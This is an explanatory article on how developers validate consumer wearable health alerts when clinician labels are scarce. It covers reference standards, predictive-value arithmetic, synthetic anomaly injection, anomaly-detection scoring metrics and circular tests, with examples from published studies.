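# Validating consumer health-monitoring AI without clinician-labelled data

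## What does consumer health-monitoring AI detect, and why are clinician labels scarce?

Consumer health-monitoring AI is software that reads the sensors in a watch, ring or phone and alerts the user when something in their body seems to have changed. Its messages range from a morning note that last night's heart rate was high to a notification of possible high blood pressure. Validating the software means finding out how often these messages are right. The obvious way is to compare them with clinician labels, which are clinicians' judgements that a person or a stretch of data shows the condition. Developers rarely have many of these labels, partly because of how the devices work.

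### From sensor to alert

Most of the signal in consumer wearables comes from photoplethysmography (PPG), in which a small lamp shines into the skin and a detector beside it measures how much light comes back. Blood absorbs light, so the reading changes with the volume of blood under the sensor at every heartbeat. *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health* (Jamieson, Chico and colleagues, 2025) lists what manufacturers derive from this signal: heart rate, heart rate variability (small differences in the time between beats), breathing rate, blood oxygen and, more recently, blood pressure. An accelerometer records movement in three directions, and many devices add a thermometer. Some watches can also record the heart's electrical activity as an electrocardiogram (ECG), but typically only for 30 seconds when the wearer asks for one.

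*From Biosignals to Bedside* (Oloko-Oba, Esenogho and Aruleba, 2026) reports that motion noise in the optical signal overlaps the frequencies of the pulse, so a simple filter often fails when the wearer is active. Most systems therefore need a step that decides which stretches of data are usable. A crude quality check may discard atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, as a bad recording.

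From the usable data the software computes a few values that change more slowly, the most familiar being resting heart rate. A single reading means little by itself. *Inter- and intraindividual variability in daily resting heart rate* (Quer, Gouda and colleagues, 2020) analysed two years of data from 92,457 Fitbit wearers and found that average resting heart rate ranged from 40 to 109 beats per minute between people, while one person's rate typically varied by only about 3 beats within a week. Age, sex, body mass index and sleep together explained at most 10% of the differences between people, so a developer cannot work out someone's normal rate from these factors. Developers therefore use a personal baseline, which is the range of values normal for one wearer, estimated from that wearer's earlier data.

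*Real-time alerting system for COVID-19 and other stress events using wearable data* (Alavi, Bogu and colleagues, 2021) describes the remaining steps of its alert in full. Each night the software averages the wearer's heart rate between midnight and 7 a.m., using only moments when the wearer took no steps. The deviation score is last night's average minus the baseline, which is the median of all that wearer's nightly averages so far. If the score reaches 4 beats per minute on successive nights, the day turns red in the wearer's app. The team chose that threshold because a typical participant's baseline varied by about 3 beats per minute over three months, and a lower threshold would have produced more false alarms.

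Some products compare the wearer with other people instead. Apple (2025) describes a hypertension (high blood pressure) feature that takes a 60-second pulse recording roughly every two hours if the wearer is sitting still. One model, trained on recordings without blood pressure data, turns each recording into a set of features. Simpler models, which Apple fitted to data from people who had also used a blood pressure cuff at home, turn those features into a risk score. The software averages the scores from waking hours over 30 days and notifies the wearer if the average passes a threshold.

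Newer research systems can add a language model as the last step. *VitalAgent* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a heart recording in 10-second windows and alerts after three windows in a row show atrial fibrillation. An optional language model then reads a summary of the last five minutes and judges how urgent the alert is. This may improve the messages, but someone still has to establish whether the wearer was in atrial fibrillation.

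### Three different messages

The final message can be "unusual for you", "you may be ill" or "you may have condition X". These are easy to confuse because the same readings can be used for all three, but each is true under different conditions.

Detecting that a reading is unusual for the wearer takes little more than arithmetic. According to Apple's guide to its Vitals app, the watch sets a typical range for heart rate, breathing rate, wrist temperature and other measures after the wearer has worn it to bed for seven days. If several measures fall outside their ranges overnight, the wearer gets a notification listing possible causes, including medication, altitude, alcohol and illness. A footnote adds that the measurements are not for medical use. The notification is correct if the sensor measured properly and the readings did leave their ranges, so a clinician's label would add nothing.

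"You may be ill" goes further, though the wording often hides it. Oura's *Health Radar* (2026) describes a ring feature called Symptom Radar, which reports no signs, minor signs or major signs of "something straining your body". Although "straining" sounds like another word for unusual, Oura says the feature looks for early signs of colds and flu. That makes its output a claim about illness, which can be wrong even when every measurement is right. Oura's *Symptom Radar* page says that the feature detects a shift in the readings and not the reason for it, and the company warns that wearers may get an alert while feeling fine or feel unwell without one.

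Apple's hypertension notification belongs to the last kind. It names a condition, so it is wrong for anyone whose blood pressure is normal, even if their pulse wave is unusual. Oura's Blood Pressure Signals feature is similar. It also analyses pulse data over 30 days for "blood pressure related patterns", but Oura presents it as a wellness feature that cannot diagnose or rule out anything. Wearers may not notice the difference, although the rules on health claims depend partly on this kind of wording.

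In the COVID-19 study, red alerts also followed drinking, stress, travel, vaccination and, in one participant, a bacterial lung infection. All of these alerts were justified if they meant "unusual for you", but false if they meant "you may have COVID-19".

### Why labels are scarce

Clinician labels are scarce first because of volume, since a watch records all day and nobody annotates the recording. *Learning Longitudinal Health Representations from EHR and Wearable Data* (2026) describes wearable signals as "almost entirely unlabeled" and attributes this to the cost and subjectivity of manual annotation. Even research datasets that include health information give little detail. Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMHC*, released over 67 million hours of data from 11,894 people, but the medical conditions come from questionnaires in which participants reported whether they had a condition,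 not when they were diagnosed. The team therefore calls these labels a proxy for the underlying health state and warns against treating its benchmark as a test of diagnosis or screening.

Many conditions are also rare at any given moment. Zhu and colleagues assembled 90.2 hours of heart recordings with rhythm labels from 69 people and got 47 episodes of atrial fibrillation. Alavi and colleagues enrolled 3,318 people over eight months of a pandemic and had 84 infections with enough watch data to analyse, 50 of which had happened before the person joined.

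High blood pressure causes no symptoms in most people, as the researcher Adam Bress points out in University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability* (2026), so a wearer cannot report it and has no reason to see a doctor about it. Apple's hypertension feature is for people who have never been diagnosed with the condition, so its intended users' medical records will show no hypertension whether or not they have it. This could mislead developers who use those records as labels.

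Labels are also scarce because wearers are mostly people going about their lives, and the company sees their pulse but not their medical history. Quer and colleagues looked for unusual episodes, defined as at least three readings within five days that were more than two standard deviations above the wearer's previous 20. They found a median of three per person over up to two years, but without clinical data they could not say what any of them meant. Sunny, Patro and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection Framework for Wearables Data*, sensibly recommend always checking detected anomalies against the wearer's health record, but a company without access to the record cannot do this. Sometimes the developer does not know whether the device was on the wrist. Schuetz and colleagues had to write rules for guessing this, since Apple's health data store does not distinguish an inactive person from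 one not wearing the device.

Clinician review takes a lot of time. In a Google evaluation described in *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025), physicians spent 77 hours on 300 ratings of how well an AI system had interpreted wearable data, lab results and surveys, or about 15 minutes per rating. At that pace, reviewing 10,000 wearers once would take more than 2,500 hours, and watch data alone might not be enough for clinicians to label each wearer correctly.

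Experts also disagree about labels. Sleep specialists divide a night's recording into short epochs and assign each one a sleep stage. *Polysomnography in Transition* (Leger, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which ten scorers from seven centres staged the same 50 recordings. All ten agreed on only 48% of the epochs, so no algorithm could match all ten on the rest.

Finally, the signal doesn't show exactly when an illness starts. A positive COVID-19 test doesn't show when the infection began either, so Alavi and colleagues counted an alert as correct if it came at any time in the 21 days before symptoms began, or before the test in people without symptoms. By that rule, the system detected 67 of 84 infections (80%). Some of those 67 people would probably have had an alert in the window even without an infection, because participants without a positive test averaged 1.1 to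 1.3 alerts in a 21-day window, compared with 3.4 for infected participants. Blood tests raise a similar problem. Oloko-Oba and colleagues note that a lab result becomes less informative about a stretch of pulse data as the time between them grows, and describe one team that gave pairs further apart in time less weight in training.

### A reference standard need not be a clinician

Validation needs a reference standard, the best available independent way of establishing whether a person has the condition. A clinician's judgement is one kind, and often not the best. For hypertension, the standard can be a blood pressure cuff. In Apple's main validation study, participants measured their own blood pressure at home twice a day for 30 days with an upper-arm monitor. Apple counted anyone whose average reached 130 systolic or 80 diastolic as hypertensive, so no doctor had to look at the pulse data.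 For atrial fibrillation, Oloko-Oba and colleagues cite a study that compared a wrist device with a 14-day ECG patch in 15-minute intervals.

So a product can lack clinician labels and still have good evidence behind it. The serious gap is the absence of any reference standard.

Blood-pressure cuff readings are cheaper to collect than clinician labels, but they still cost money. Apple used data from more than 100,000 study participants to develop the algorithm, but its labelled development sets included 9,330 people in total. The main analysis of the final study excluded 366 of the 2,229 people enrolled, mostly because they had too little watch or cuff data or had major protocol violations.

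### What the labels are for

To see what a developer loses without clinician labels, suppose 10,000 people wear a device for 30 days, and 500 of them have the condition its alert is meant to detect. Each person counts once, as flagged or not flagged.

| Invented alert, 30 days | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 950 | 1,150 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 8,550 | 8,850 |
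| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of the tested population that has the condition, here 500 of 10,000, or 5%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, here 200 of 500, or 40%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the system does not flag, here 8,550 of 9,500, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 200 of 1,150, or 17%, so roughly five in six flagged people do not have it.

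That surprises people who hear "90% specificity" and think of a test that is right nine times in ten. The reason is that the healthy group is 19 times larger than the affected one, so a small error rate among the healthy produces more alerts than a fair success rate among the ill. In general:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

For the invented alert, this is 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.095), which gives the same 17%. Overall accuracy would be even more misleading, because the alert classifies 8,750 of the 10,000 wearers correctly, while a device that never alerted anyone would classify 9,500 correctly.

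These numbers are realistic. Apple's feature had a sensitivity of 41.2% and a specificity of 92.3%. Its PPV looks much higher, because undiagnosed hypertension is much more common than 5%, but it varies with the wearer, so a single quoted PPV won't hold for every buyer. University of Utah Health reports estimates that an alert raises the probability of hypertension from 14% to 47% in adults under 30, and from 45% to 81% in those aged 60 and over. Without an alert, the estimated probability is still 10% in the younger group and 34% in the older one.

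For their COVID-19 alert, Alavi and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 80%, measured per person, and a specificity of 87.7%, measured per day. Since each person wears the watch for many days, the share of uninfected people who never see a red alert must be lower than 87.7%.

Without a reference standard, the developer of the invented alert sees only the right-hand column: 1,150 people flagged, 8,850 not. An excellent detector and a useless one could both produce those totals. Developers have several substitutes for the missing columns. One is to insert synthetic anomalies, artificial changes of known place and size, into real or simulated data and count how many the detector finds. Another is a proxy label, an easier signal used instead of the reference standard, such as a wearer's report of feeling ill. A third is user agreement, the share of alerts that wearers say are right or fit how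 they feel. A fourth is partial verification, which applies the reference standard to only some people, usually the flagged ones, and uses statistics to estimate how many of the 8,850 unflagged people have the condition.

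## How are synthetic anomalies made and scored?

Synthetic anomalies are the only one of these substitutes that needs nothing from wearers beyond recordings the developer already has. The developer chooses the place and size of every inserted change, so nobody has to establish who was ill. However, the score depends largely on those choices.

### An injection test, step by step

*Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (Berghaus, 2026) gives a complete recipe for making and scoring synthetic anomalies. Berghaus had a language model rewrite a short detection program about 100 times and needed a way to score each version without real labels. The recipe is for any time series, but it fits a record of nightly heart rates with little change.

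The tester starts with data that should contain nothing unusual. With consumer wearables, the tester has to assume this because nobody has labelled the data. If the detector flags an unexplained episode like those Quer and colleagues found in Fitbit data, the test counts it as a false alarm.

Next, the tester holds out a period of data. Berghaus sets aside the last 30% of the training data, with a minimum of 128 readings, and inserts anomalies only there. The detector learns what is normal from the earlier data. Anomalies in that data would widen the personal baseline, and the detector would miss more anomalies.

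Then the tester picks the types of anomaly. Berghaus's generator has eleven, and these five are the easiest to picture on a watch:

| Type | What the generator does | A possible equivalent on a watch |
|---|---|---|
| Spike | Moves one reading by 6 to 40 standard deviations | One reading of 150 beats per minute during sleep |
| Level shift | Raises or lowers a whole stretch by 0.5 to 4 standard deviations | Resting heart rate a few beats higher for a week |
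| Drift | Adds a steady ramp that rises by up to 4 standard deviations | Heart rate creeping up over a month |
| Frozen sensor | Repeats the first value of the stretch | Exactly the same heart rate all night |
| Displaced rhythm | Rotates the stretch in time | The lowest heart rate of the day in mid-afternoon |

Another type copies a real stretch from elsewhere in the same recording. On a watch, this could mean pasting a workout into a night's sleep. Frozen sensors, displaced rhythms and pasted stretches can all stay within the wearer's normal range, where a simple limit on the value won't catch them. For that reason, Berghaus weighted the single-signal mix towards these types, and warns that a detector chosen using synthetic anomalies may miss anomalies the generator imitates poorly.

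A good test also includes harmless changes that the detector should ignore. *CFD-Guided Detection of Concept Drift in Multimodal Physiologic Signals* (2026) counts added noise, slow wandering of the signal and changes in breathing as benign. Its labels come from the type of change and not from clinicians, so the score measures agreement with the testers' idea of what matters. It may not predict performance on real illness.

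For single signals, Berghaus inserts at least three anomalous stretches of 4 to 220 readings, at least 32 readings apart, until about 2% of the held-out data is anomalous. The tester has to choose lengths that make sense for the body, because 220 readings could cover less than four hours if taken every minute or more than seven months if taken nightly.

The generator sets the size of each anomaly in standard deviations of the signal, estimated so that a few extreme readings have little effect. A shift of two standard deviations is 6 beats per minute for a wearer whose nightly heart rate has a standard deviation of 3, and 10 for a wearer with a standard deviation of 5. This makes the test equally hard for everyone, but the effect of an infection probably doesn't scale with a wearer's normal variation. An infection that raises both wearers' heart rates by 6 beats per minute causes a shift of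 2 standard deviations for the first and only 1.2 for the second.

Berghaus inserts the anomalies with a fixed random seed, the number that determines all the random choices, so that every detector is tested on the same data. Keeping the original recording also helps identify alarms that the insertion did not cause, because they sound on the original too. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for tampering with medical sensor data, keeps the clean heart signal for every inserted change and compares the alarms on the two versions.

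Finally, the detector runs without being told where the anomalies are, and the tester scores its output. In *HiMe*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) used this method on real consumer data to test a health assistant of the same name, in which a language model writes its own alert rules. They injected anomalies because none of their datasets had labels for real ones. They replayed recordings in time order, so that a rule could use only the readings up to that moment. They overwrote some readings with heart rate spikes and drops, a sustained fast heart rate, a blood oxygen level of 86% and a low heart rate variability value. An alert counted only if it came within 45 minutes of the start of the change and a second language model judged that the message described the change.

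The team tested each language model on 47 injected events, and the share found ranged from 29% to 89% depending on which model wrote the rules. This share excludes events for which the rule never fired, so the 89% is not a sensitivity, and the share of all injected events found could be much lower.

### The size of the anomaly sets the score

A simple detector might flag any night on which heart rate is more than 2 standard deviations above the wearer's baseline. If the tester raises one night's heart rate by *d* standard deviations, the detector flags that night whenever its ordinary variation is above 2 − *d*. If normal nights follow a bell curve and the baseline is known exactly, the chance of this is Φ(*d* − 2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve lying below *x* standard deviations.

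| Size of a one-night shift | Flagged, threshold of 2 | Flagged, threshold of 2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None (a normal night) | 2.3% | 0.35% |
| 1 standard deviation | 16% | 4% |
| 2 standard deviations | 50% | 24% |
| 3 standard deviations | 84% | 62% |
| 4 standard deviations | 98% | 90% |

With the threshold at 2, a tester who inserts equal numbers of shifts of 1 and 2 standard deviations will report that the detector finds 33% of anomalies, while one who inserts shifts of 3 and 4 will report 91% for the same detector. If the level shifts were spread evenly between 0.5 and 4 standard deviations, as in Berghaus's recipe, and were all upward, it would find 57%. Berghaus shifts the signal down as often as up, and this detector looks only for rises, so it would find 28%. A single detection rate therefore means little unless the developer also gives the sizes of the shifts, and a table like this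 one is much more useful.

The top row matters as much as the others because even a 2.3% chance of flagging a normal night adds up. If nights are independent, about half of healthy wearers would get at least one alert in a 30-night month, since the chance of getting none is 0.977^30, or about 50%.

Over 30 days, the invented alert from the previous section flags 950 of the 9,500 people without the condition, while a nightly detector with a threshold of 2 would flag about 4,700. To match the invented alert's 90% specificity, the nightly detector would need a threshold of about 2.7, and it would then catch only 24% of one-night shifts of 2 standard deviations. When a detection rate is reported without the matching rate of false alerts, a developer can improve it just by lowering the threshold.

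Real nights are not independent, because heart rate that is high one night tends to be high the next. False alerts therefore bunch together, and fewer than half of healthy wearers would get one while some would get several. An imperfect baseline has the opposite effect, increasing the number of healthy wearers who get a false alert. If the detector estimates both the average and the standard deviation from only seven earlier nights, it will flag about 5.5% of normal nights instead of 2.3%.

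Detection also depends on how long the anomaly lasts. The detector catches only 16% of one-night shifts of 1 standard deviation, but if the same shift lasts seven nights, the chance of flagging at least one of them is 70%, compared with 15% for seven normal nights. The choice of length can make a sensible detector look useless. The COVID-19 alert by Alavi and colleagues required high readings on successive nights, so a rule like theirs would miss almost every one-night shift, however large.

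### Points, events and people

The tester also has to decide what counts as a success. Suppose a wearer has 30 nights of data and the tester raises the readings on six nights in a row. The detector flags two of those six and one normal night.

Scoring by point, which here means by night, gives two hits, one false alarm and four misses. Researchers usually summarise such counts with precision (PPV under another name, here 2 of 3 flagged nights) and recall (sensitivity under another name, here 2 of 6 anomalous nights). The F1 score combines the two on a scale from 0 to 1:

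F1 = (2 × hits) ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For this wearer it is 4 ÷ 9, or 0.44. Scoring by event counts the six nights as one anomaly, which the detector found, and the stray alert as one false event, giving an F1 of 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67.

Scoring by person is simpler still. The wearer had an anomaly and got an alert, so the detector succeeded. This is closest to what a buyer wants to know, and it is how people are counted for the invented alert, but it also counts lucky alerts, so the detector would have succeeded even if the stray alert had been its only one. Since the 2-standard-deviation detector flags about half of unaltered wearers within 30 nights, flagging half of the altered ones would not be evidence that it detects the anomalies.

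Scoring by point can seem too harsh, because one alert may be enough to make someone act. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives this as the reason for point adjustment, a method that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018. If the detector flags any point inside an anomaly, the tester counts every point in that anomaly as found. For the wearer above, the four misses become hits, and F1 rises from 0.44 to 0.92. In the paper's illustration, F1 for the same predictions rises from 0.32 to 0.85.

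Point adjustment inflates scores when anomalies are long, because even random guesses will probably hit one somewhere. In 1,000 readings with a single anomaly 100 readings long, a detector that flags 2% of readings at random will on average flag 2 inside the anomaly and 18 outside, for an F1 of about 0.03. But it has an 87% chance of flagging at least one reading in the anomaly, and point adjustment then counts all 100 as detected. That raises F1 to 200 ÷ 218, or about 0.92.

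Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* that random scores could match the best published methods under point adjustment. Even without it, an untrained model did about as well as existing methods, which suggests that the scoring rule was not the field's only problem.

Kim and colleagues proposed one replacement, PA%K, which credits the whole anomaly only if the detector flags more than a set percentage, K, of it. The random guesser above flags 2%, so with K at 20% it would get no extra credit. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) proves that a PA%K score still rises whenever a detector flags any part of an anomaly it had missed completely. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes another replacement, which gives credit only if the alert comes within the first few readings of the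 anomaly. This suits products that promise early warning. Where any warning during the anomaly will do, the paper recommends the composite F-score, which measures recall by event and precision by point. The random guesser's precision is 10%, so its composite score cannot exceed about 0.18.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, compared more than 20 metrics and found that they differ by up to tenfold in how well they separate real detectors from random guessing. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether uninformative scores can still do well on the metrics meant to replace point-adjusted F1. As a check, Lyu first confirmed that random scores reach a point-adjusted F1 of 0.891 on artificial data. The main test used 250 recordings from a public anomaly archive, with five other benchmarks as a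 cross-check. For each recording and metric, Lyu tested whether random or otherwise uninformative scores could reach 90% of the best result from six real detectors.

A single random attempt rarely succeeded. Affiliation-F1, which gives credit for alerts near an anomaly in time, was the worst replacement metric, with random attempts succeeding on only 11% of recordings. For PA%K and the metrics based on precision and recall, they succeeded on 1% to 2%.

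The results changed when Lyu made several attempts and kept the best. Lyu calls a metric gameable when the success rate reaches a quarter of recordings. Affiliation-F1 had passed that level with three attempts and reached 98% with 41. Metrics based on the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate, became gameable after about 9 to 11 attempts and reached 60% or more at 41. PA%K and most of the precision-based metrics stayed at 14% or below, although several of them reached 25% or more on another benchmark, NAB.

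The reason resembles the PPV problem in the previous section. Anomalies typically make up 0.34% of a recording in the main archive, so nearly all random flags are false and precision stays close to zero however many times someone tries. The area under the ROC curve is about 0.5 for a random score, but with one short anomaly per recording it varies a lot by chance, so the best of many attempts can look excellent. Affiliation-F1 is already 0.68 for a typical random score, and it barely drops when a detector's flag is four times the anomaly's length away from the anomaly. An alert twelve nights away from a three-night fever would still score well.

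Lyu recommends preferring precision-based metrics and reporting how many attempts it took to get a score. A company that tries 40 versions of an alert on the same injected anomalies and reports the best one has the same problem, even if nobody meant to cheat. For a consumer product, the clearest report probably gives the share of inserted events detected at each size and the average number of alerts per month for a wearer whose data is unaltered. The 2-standard-deviation detector would give about 0.7 alerts per month.

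### Wholly simulated wearers

A tester can also simulate the whole person. This rules out hidden illness in the "clean" data and lets the tester record what truly happened separately from what the device reported.

In *AskWearables*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) used ten synthetic people, each with 45 days of data. They gave nine of them one complication each, in most cases a fault in the data. One person's watch stopped syncing for the last three days, another had five missing days, and a third had a phone that recorded many of the same steps as the watch. A few complications were changes in the person instead, such as three nights with 110 minutes less sleep than usual. They then asked nine language models 100 questions about these people and marked the answers against the true record. This tests whether an assistant reads wearable data correctly, but not whether an alert detects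 illness.

Given the raw data, the models answered 83% of questions correctly. They did worst on the person whose watch had stopped syncing (73%) and the one with missing days (74%). In the case with duplicate steps, one model added the phone's count to the watch's and reported 11,405 steps instead of 7,409. Accuracy rose to 97% with AskWearables, which does the calculations in ordinary code and passes the model a short summary.

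Some of that gain comes from the design of the test. In 37 of the raw-data runs, the model ran out of output space before answering, and for one question, about trends, the correct answers matched the rule that AskWearables itself uses. Excluding those runs and that question reduces the gain from 14 points to 7. The team also tried another group's benchmark, which also used synthetic users. On the questions AskWearables was meant to answer, it was 50% accurate, compared with 56% for raw data. Developers who write both the system and the simulated people can easily build the same assumptions into both, so a result on someone else's simulation is stronger evidence.

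In *ESL-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 people for one to five years each. Each daily reading is the sum of a personal baseline, some carry-over from the day before, the effects of events such as an illness or a new exercise routine, and random noise. The record lists how each event affects each measurement, so the cause of any change is known.

An event's effect builds up gradually and then fades, which is closer to how an illness develops than a level shift that starts and stops overnight. For example, an illness that adds 6 beats per minute to resting heart rate, with a two-day onset and a six-day fade, reaches half its effect after one day and about 95% after two. Once the illness ends, the effect decays exponentially, and two days later 37% of it remains, or about 2 beats per minute. When events overlap, the simulator adds their effects and caps the total, so that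 three minor problems cannot produce an impossible heart rate.

The team wrote 10,000 questions about the simulated people and tested several kinds of AI system, using models from early 2026 or earlier. Overall accuracy ranged from 36% to 63%. The systems scored between 36% and 76% on questions about abnormal results, such as whether a blood test had ever been out of range. The hardest questions asked which events explained a change, and no system got more than 31% of those right. About nine events were affecting each simulated person on an average day, so the cause of a change was hard to identify even with perfect records.

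The simulated people have device data for every day, while real wearers have gaps when they don't wear their watches. A language model chose the size of each event's effect, and clinicians reviewed only a sample. Li and colleagues say that the benchmark is not a physiological simulator and that its effect sizes are not clinical ones. They call it a necessary-condition test, meaning that a system that fails on data this regular is unlikely to work on real records, but one that passes may still fail on them.

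## When does success on synthetic anomalies carry over to real illness?

A high score on an injection test shows that a detector can find changes like the inserted ones. That success carries over to real illness only if the illness changes the signal the device records, the change is roughly the same shape and size as the inserted one, and ordinary life rarely causes the same change. The test does not check these conditions, so a high score is no evidence that they hold.

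The score can therefore be far from the true sensitivity. Suppose the invented alert, which has a true sensitivity of 40%, flags 90% of wearers whose data contains an inserted change. Both figures can be correct if only three in eight people with the condition show a change like the inserted one and the alert flags the others at the 10% rate of healthy wearers. It then flags 0.9 × 3/8 + 0.1 × 5/8 = 40% of people with the condition. A developer who mistook the 90% for sensitivity would expect the alert to find 450 of the 500 affected wearers instead of 200, and would put the PPV at 32% instead of 17%.

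### How real changes differ from inserted ones

Many people with high blood pressure have a normal resting heart rate, so a detector could find nearly all the heart rate rises a developer inserts and still fail to detect the condition. Infections often raise heart rate, but not always by enough to notice. The COVID-19 alert by Alavi and colleagues missed a fifth of infections.

Real changes also build up and fade, whereas an inserted level shift jumps to its full size at once. *Characterization of Influenza-Like Illness Burden Using Commercial Wearable Sensor Data* found that the readings of people with flu generally began to change the day before symptoms and peaked on the day symptoms started or the day after. This gradual change can make even a short illness harder to detect. If heart rate is 2 standard deviations above the baseline for three nights and nights are independent, the simple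 detector with a threshold of 2 has an 88% chance of flagging at least one of them. If the rise is 1, then 2, then 1 standard deviation, the chance is 65%. A rule that needs two flagged nights in a row would catch 38% of the flat rises and only 15% of the gradual ones, although both have the same peak.

The size of the change in a person's readings depends on how ill they are. *Prediction and detection of side effects severity following COVID-19 and influenza vaccinations* compared people's smartwatch readings before and after a vaccination. Those who reported moderate to severe side effects mostly had a large rise in heart rate, those with mild ones had a much smaller rise, and those with no general reaction had a slight one. A tester who inserts only large shifts is in effect testing on the people with the strongest reactions, and one who wants a realistic mix of mild and severe cases has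 to guess the proportions.

The hardest problem is that everyday events can raise heart rate as much as illness does. If an evening of drinking and an infection each raise it by 6 beats per minute, no detector can tell them apart from heart rate alone. Suppose a healthy wearer drinks on four nights a month and their heart rate rises by 2 standard deviations each time. The simple detector will then give them about 2.6 alerts a month instead of 0.7. Travel, stress, hard exercise and a loose strap can add more. None of these false alerts will appear in the test results if the simulated wearers never drink or travel.

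### Circular tests

An injection test is circular when its cases come from the same assumptions as the system. Misro, Sharma and Gowda (2026) describe a clear example in *Veritas-RPM* and acknowledge the problem. Their system screens alerts from patients whom the British National Health Service (NHS) monitors at home, to stop false alarms before they reach clinical staff. Six specialist components each handle one source of false alarms, such as a displaced sensor, movement, or a lung disease that keeps a patient's blood oxygen permanently low.

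To test the system, the team drew up 98 false-alarm scenarios from published studies, real monitoring records and a company database of about 285 cases. For each scenario they wrote down the signal pattern, its cause and the component responsible for it. They then generated 530 one-minute stretches of simulated readings from these specifications. The system correctly suppressed 82 of the 98 false alarms (84%). Five of the six components made no mistakes on the 49 cases that belonged to them alone.

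Three separate teams did the work, but the circularity remains because the clinical lead who built the list of false alarms had also specified the six components and designed their thresholds. The result of 49 out of 49 therefore shows mainly that the software follows its own rules. Misro and colleagues say that their method removes any mismatch between the test data and the system's assumptions, "a condition that will not hold in prospective real-world evaluation". They present the result as a check on the design, not an estimate of real performance, and plan a test on 200 real NHS cases.

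Apart from its circularity, the test is limited because all 98 cases were false alarms. A program that suppressed every alarm would have scored 98 out of 98, but in a hospital it would have suppressed every genuine alarm too. The results therefore can't show how many genuine alarms the system would suppress, which is probably what a hospital most needs to know.

The mistakes are more informative than the successes. Of the 16 false alarms that got through, 15 came from cases where the system had to settle a conflict or where a sensor problem overlapped with something else. Seven of the 16 involved a device warning too vague for the system to interpret. Although the test favoured the system, it still exposed a weakness, and the team now knows what to fix.

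*DIASENTINEL* (Shueh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital system that estimates diabetes risk from patients' records and uses a language model to write a report on each patient. Fixed rules check the report for four kinds of error, such as a lab value that differs from the record. The team made three faulty test cases for each rule, and the rules caught all 12 and passed 12 clean cases. Since each rule was tested only on the kind of error it was written to catch, this mostly confirms that the rules work as intended. Even for those kinds of error, 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 74%. Shueh and colleagues say the result does not establish reliability in real clinical use.

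The perfect score also does not measure the ability to detect diabetes. The risk model had a separate test on the records of 4,982 real patients. At its default threshold, it caught 47% of those who developed diabetes within a year, and only 16% of the patients it flagged developed diabetes in that time.

### Do scores on inserted anomalies predict scores on real ones?

There is some evidence that success on synthetic anomalies carries over when the task is to choose between detectors. In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Time-series Anomaly Detection*, Goswami, Challu and colleagues (2022) tested whether a developer without labels could pick a good detector by seeing which one does best on inserted anomalies. They used 19 versions of five detection methods and ten labelled datasets, including heart recordings, blood pressure, breathing and walking. For each dataset, they chose the version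 that did best on one type of inserted anomaly, then used the labels to compare it with a random choice, the best of the 19 versions, and a choice based on labels for 20% of the data.

| Basis for choosing the detector | Datasets where it clearly beat a random choice | Datasets where it clearly fell short of the best version |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted spikes | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Inserted noise | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
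| Inserted changes of speed | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Inserted changes of scale | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Labels for 20% of the data | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Depending on which of the nine types of anomaly was inserted, the chosen version beat a randomly chosen one on 3 to 8 datasets and fell short of the best version on 6 to 9. No type led to a clearly worse choice than the partial labels did on more than one dataset. This helps developers, because inserting anomalies takes almost no effort, while labelling a fifth of a dataset can take clinicians weeks.

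However, the best of 19 detectors can still miss most illness, so the result supports using injected anomalies to rank detectors, not to estimate their sensitivity. The team also scored the detectors with point-adjusted F1, which can make even random guesses look good. Some of the labelled anomalies were themselves artificial. Nine of the ten datasets came from an archive that mixes natural anomalies with realistic synthetic ones, and its creators had added noise or distortion to 100 of the 250 recordings. Goswami and colleagues suggest this may be why inserted noise worked well.

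The type of anomaly also mattered a lot. The team used the real labels to find which five of the nine types worked best, and recommends the same five for new datasets. That may be reasonable, but nobody can check it without labels. Medical knowledge may be a better guide for choosing types. Changes of speed worked well on the breathing data, probably because slowed breathing is a common anomaly there and a sign of sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops and starts.

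Abdelmaksoud, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RAMSeS*, rightly object that this method assumes synthetic anomalies resemble real ones, but the assumption is hard to avoid. Their own system for choosing detectors also relies on artificial anomalies, including borderline cases made by a neural network, noise placed close to the alert threshold and randomly varied anomalies. Using more types makes it less likely that a detector will be chosen just because it suits one of them, but it doesn't show that any of them resembles an illness.

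Another option is to make the anomalies more realistic. *CAST* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) built a generator that learns from heart recordings with labelled anomalies. It reduces a real anomaly to a short code for its shape, then adds an anomaly of that shape to a normal recording, fitted to the surrounding heartbeats. Seven detectors were trained on the generated anomalies and tested on real ones from three ECG databases. Their average F1 was between 0.83 and 0.94, compared with 0.73 to 0.84 when they were trained on anomalies from the best rival generator for each database.

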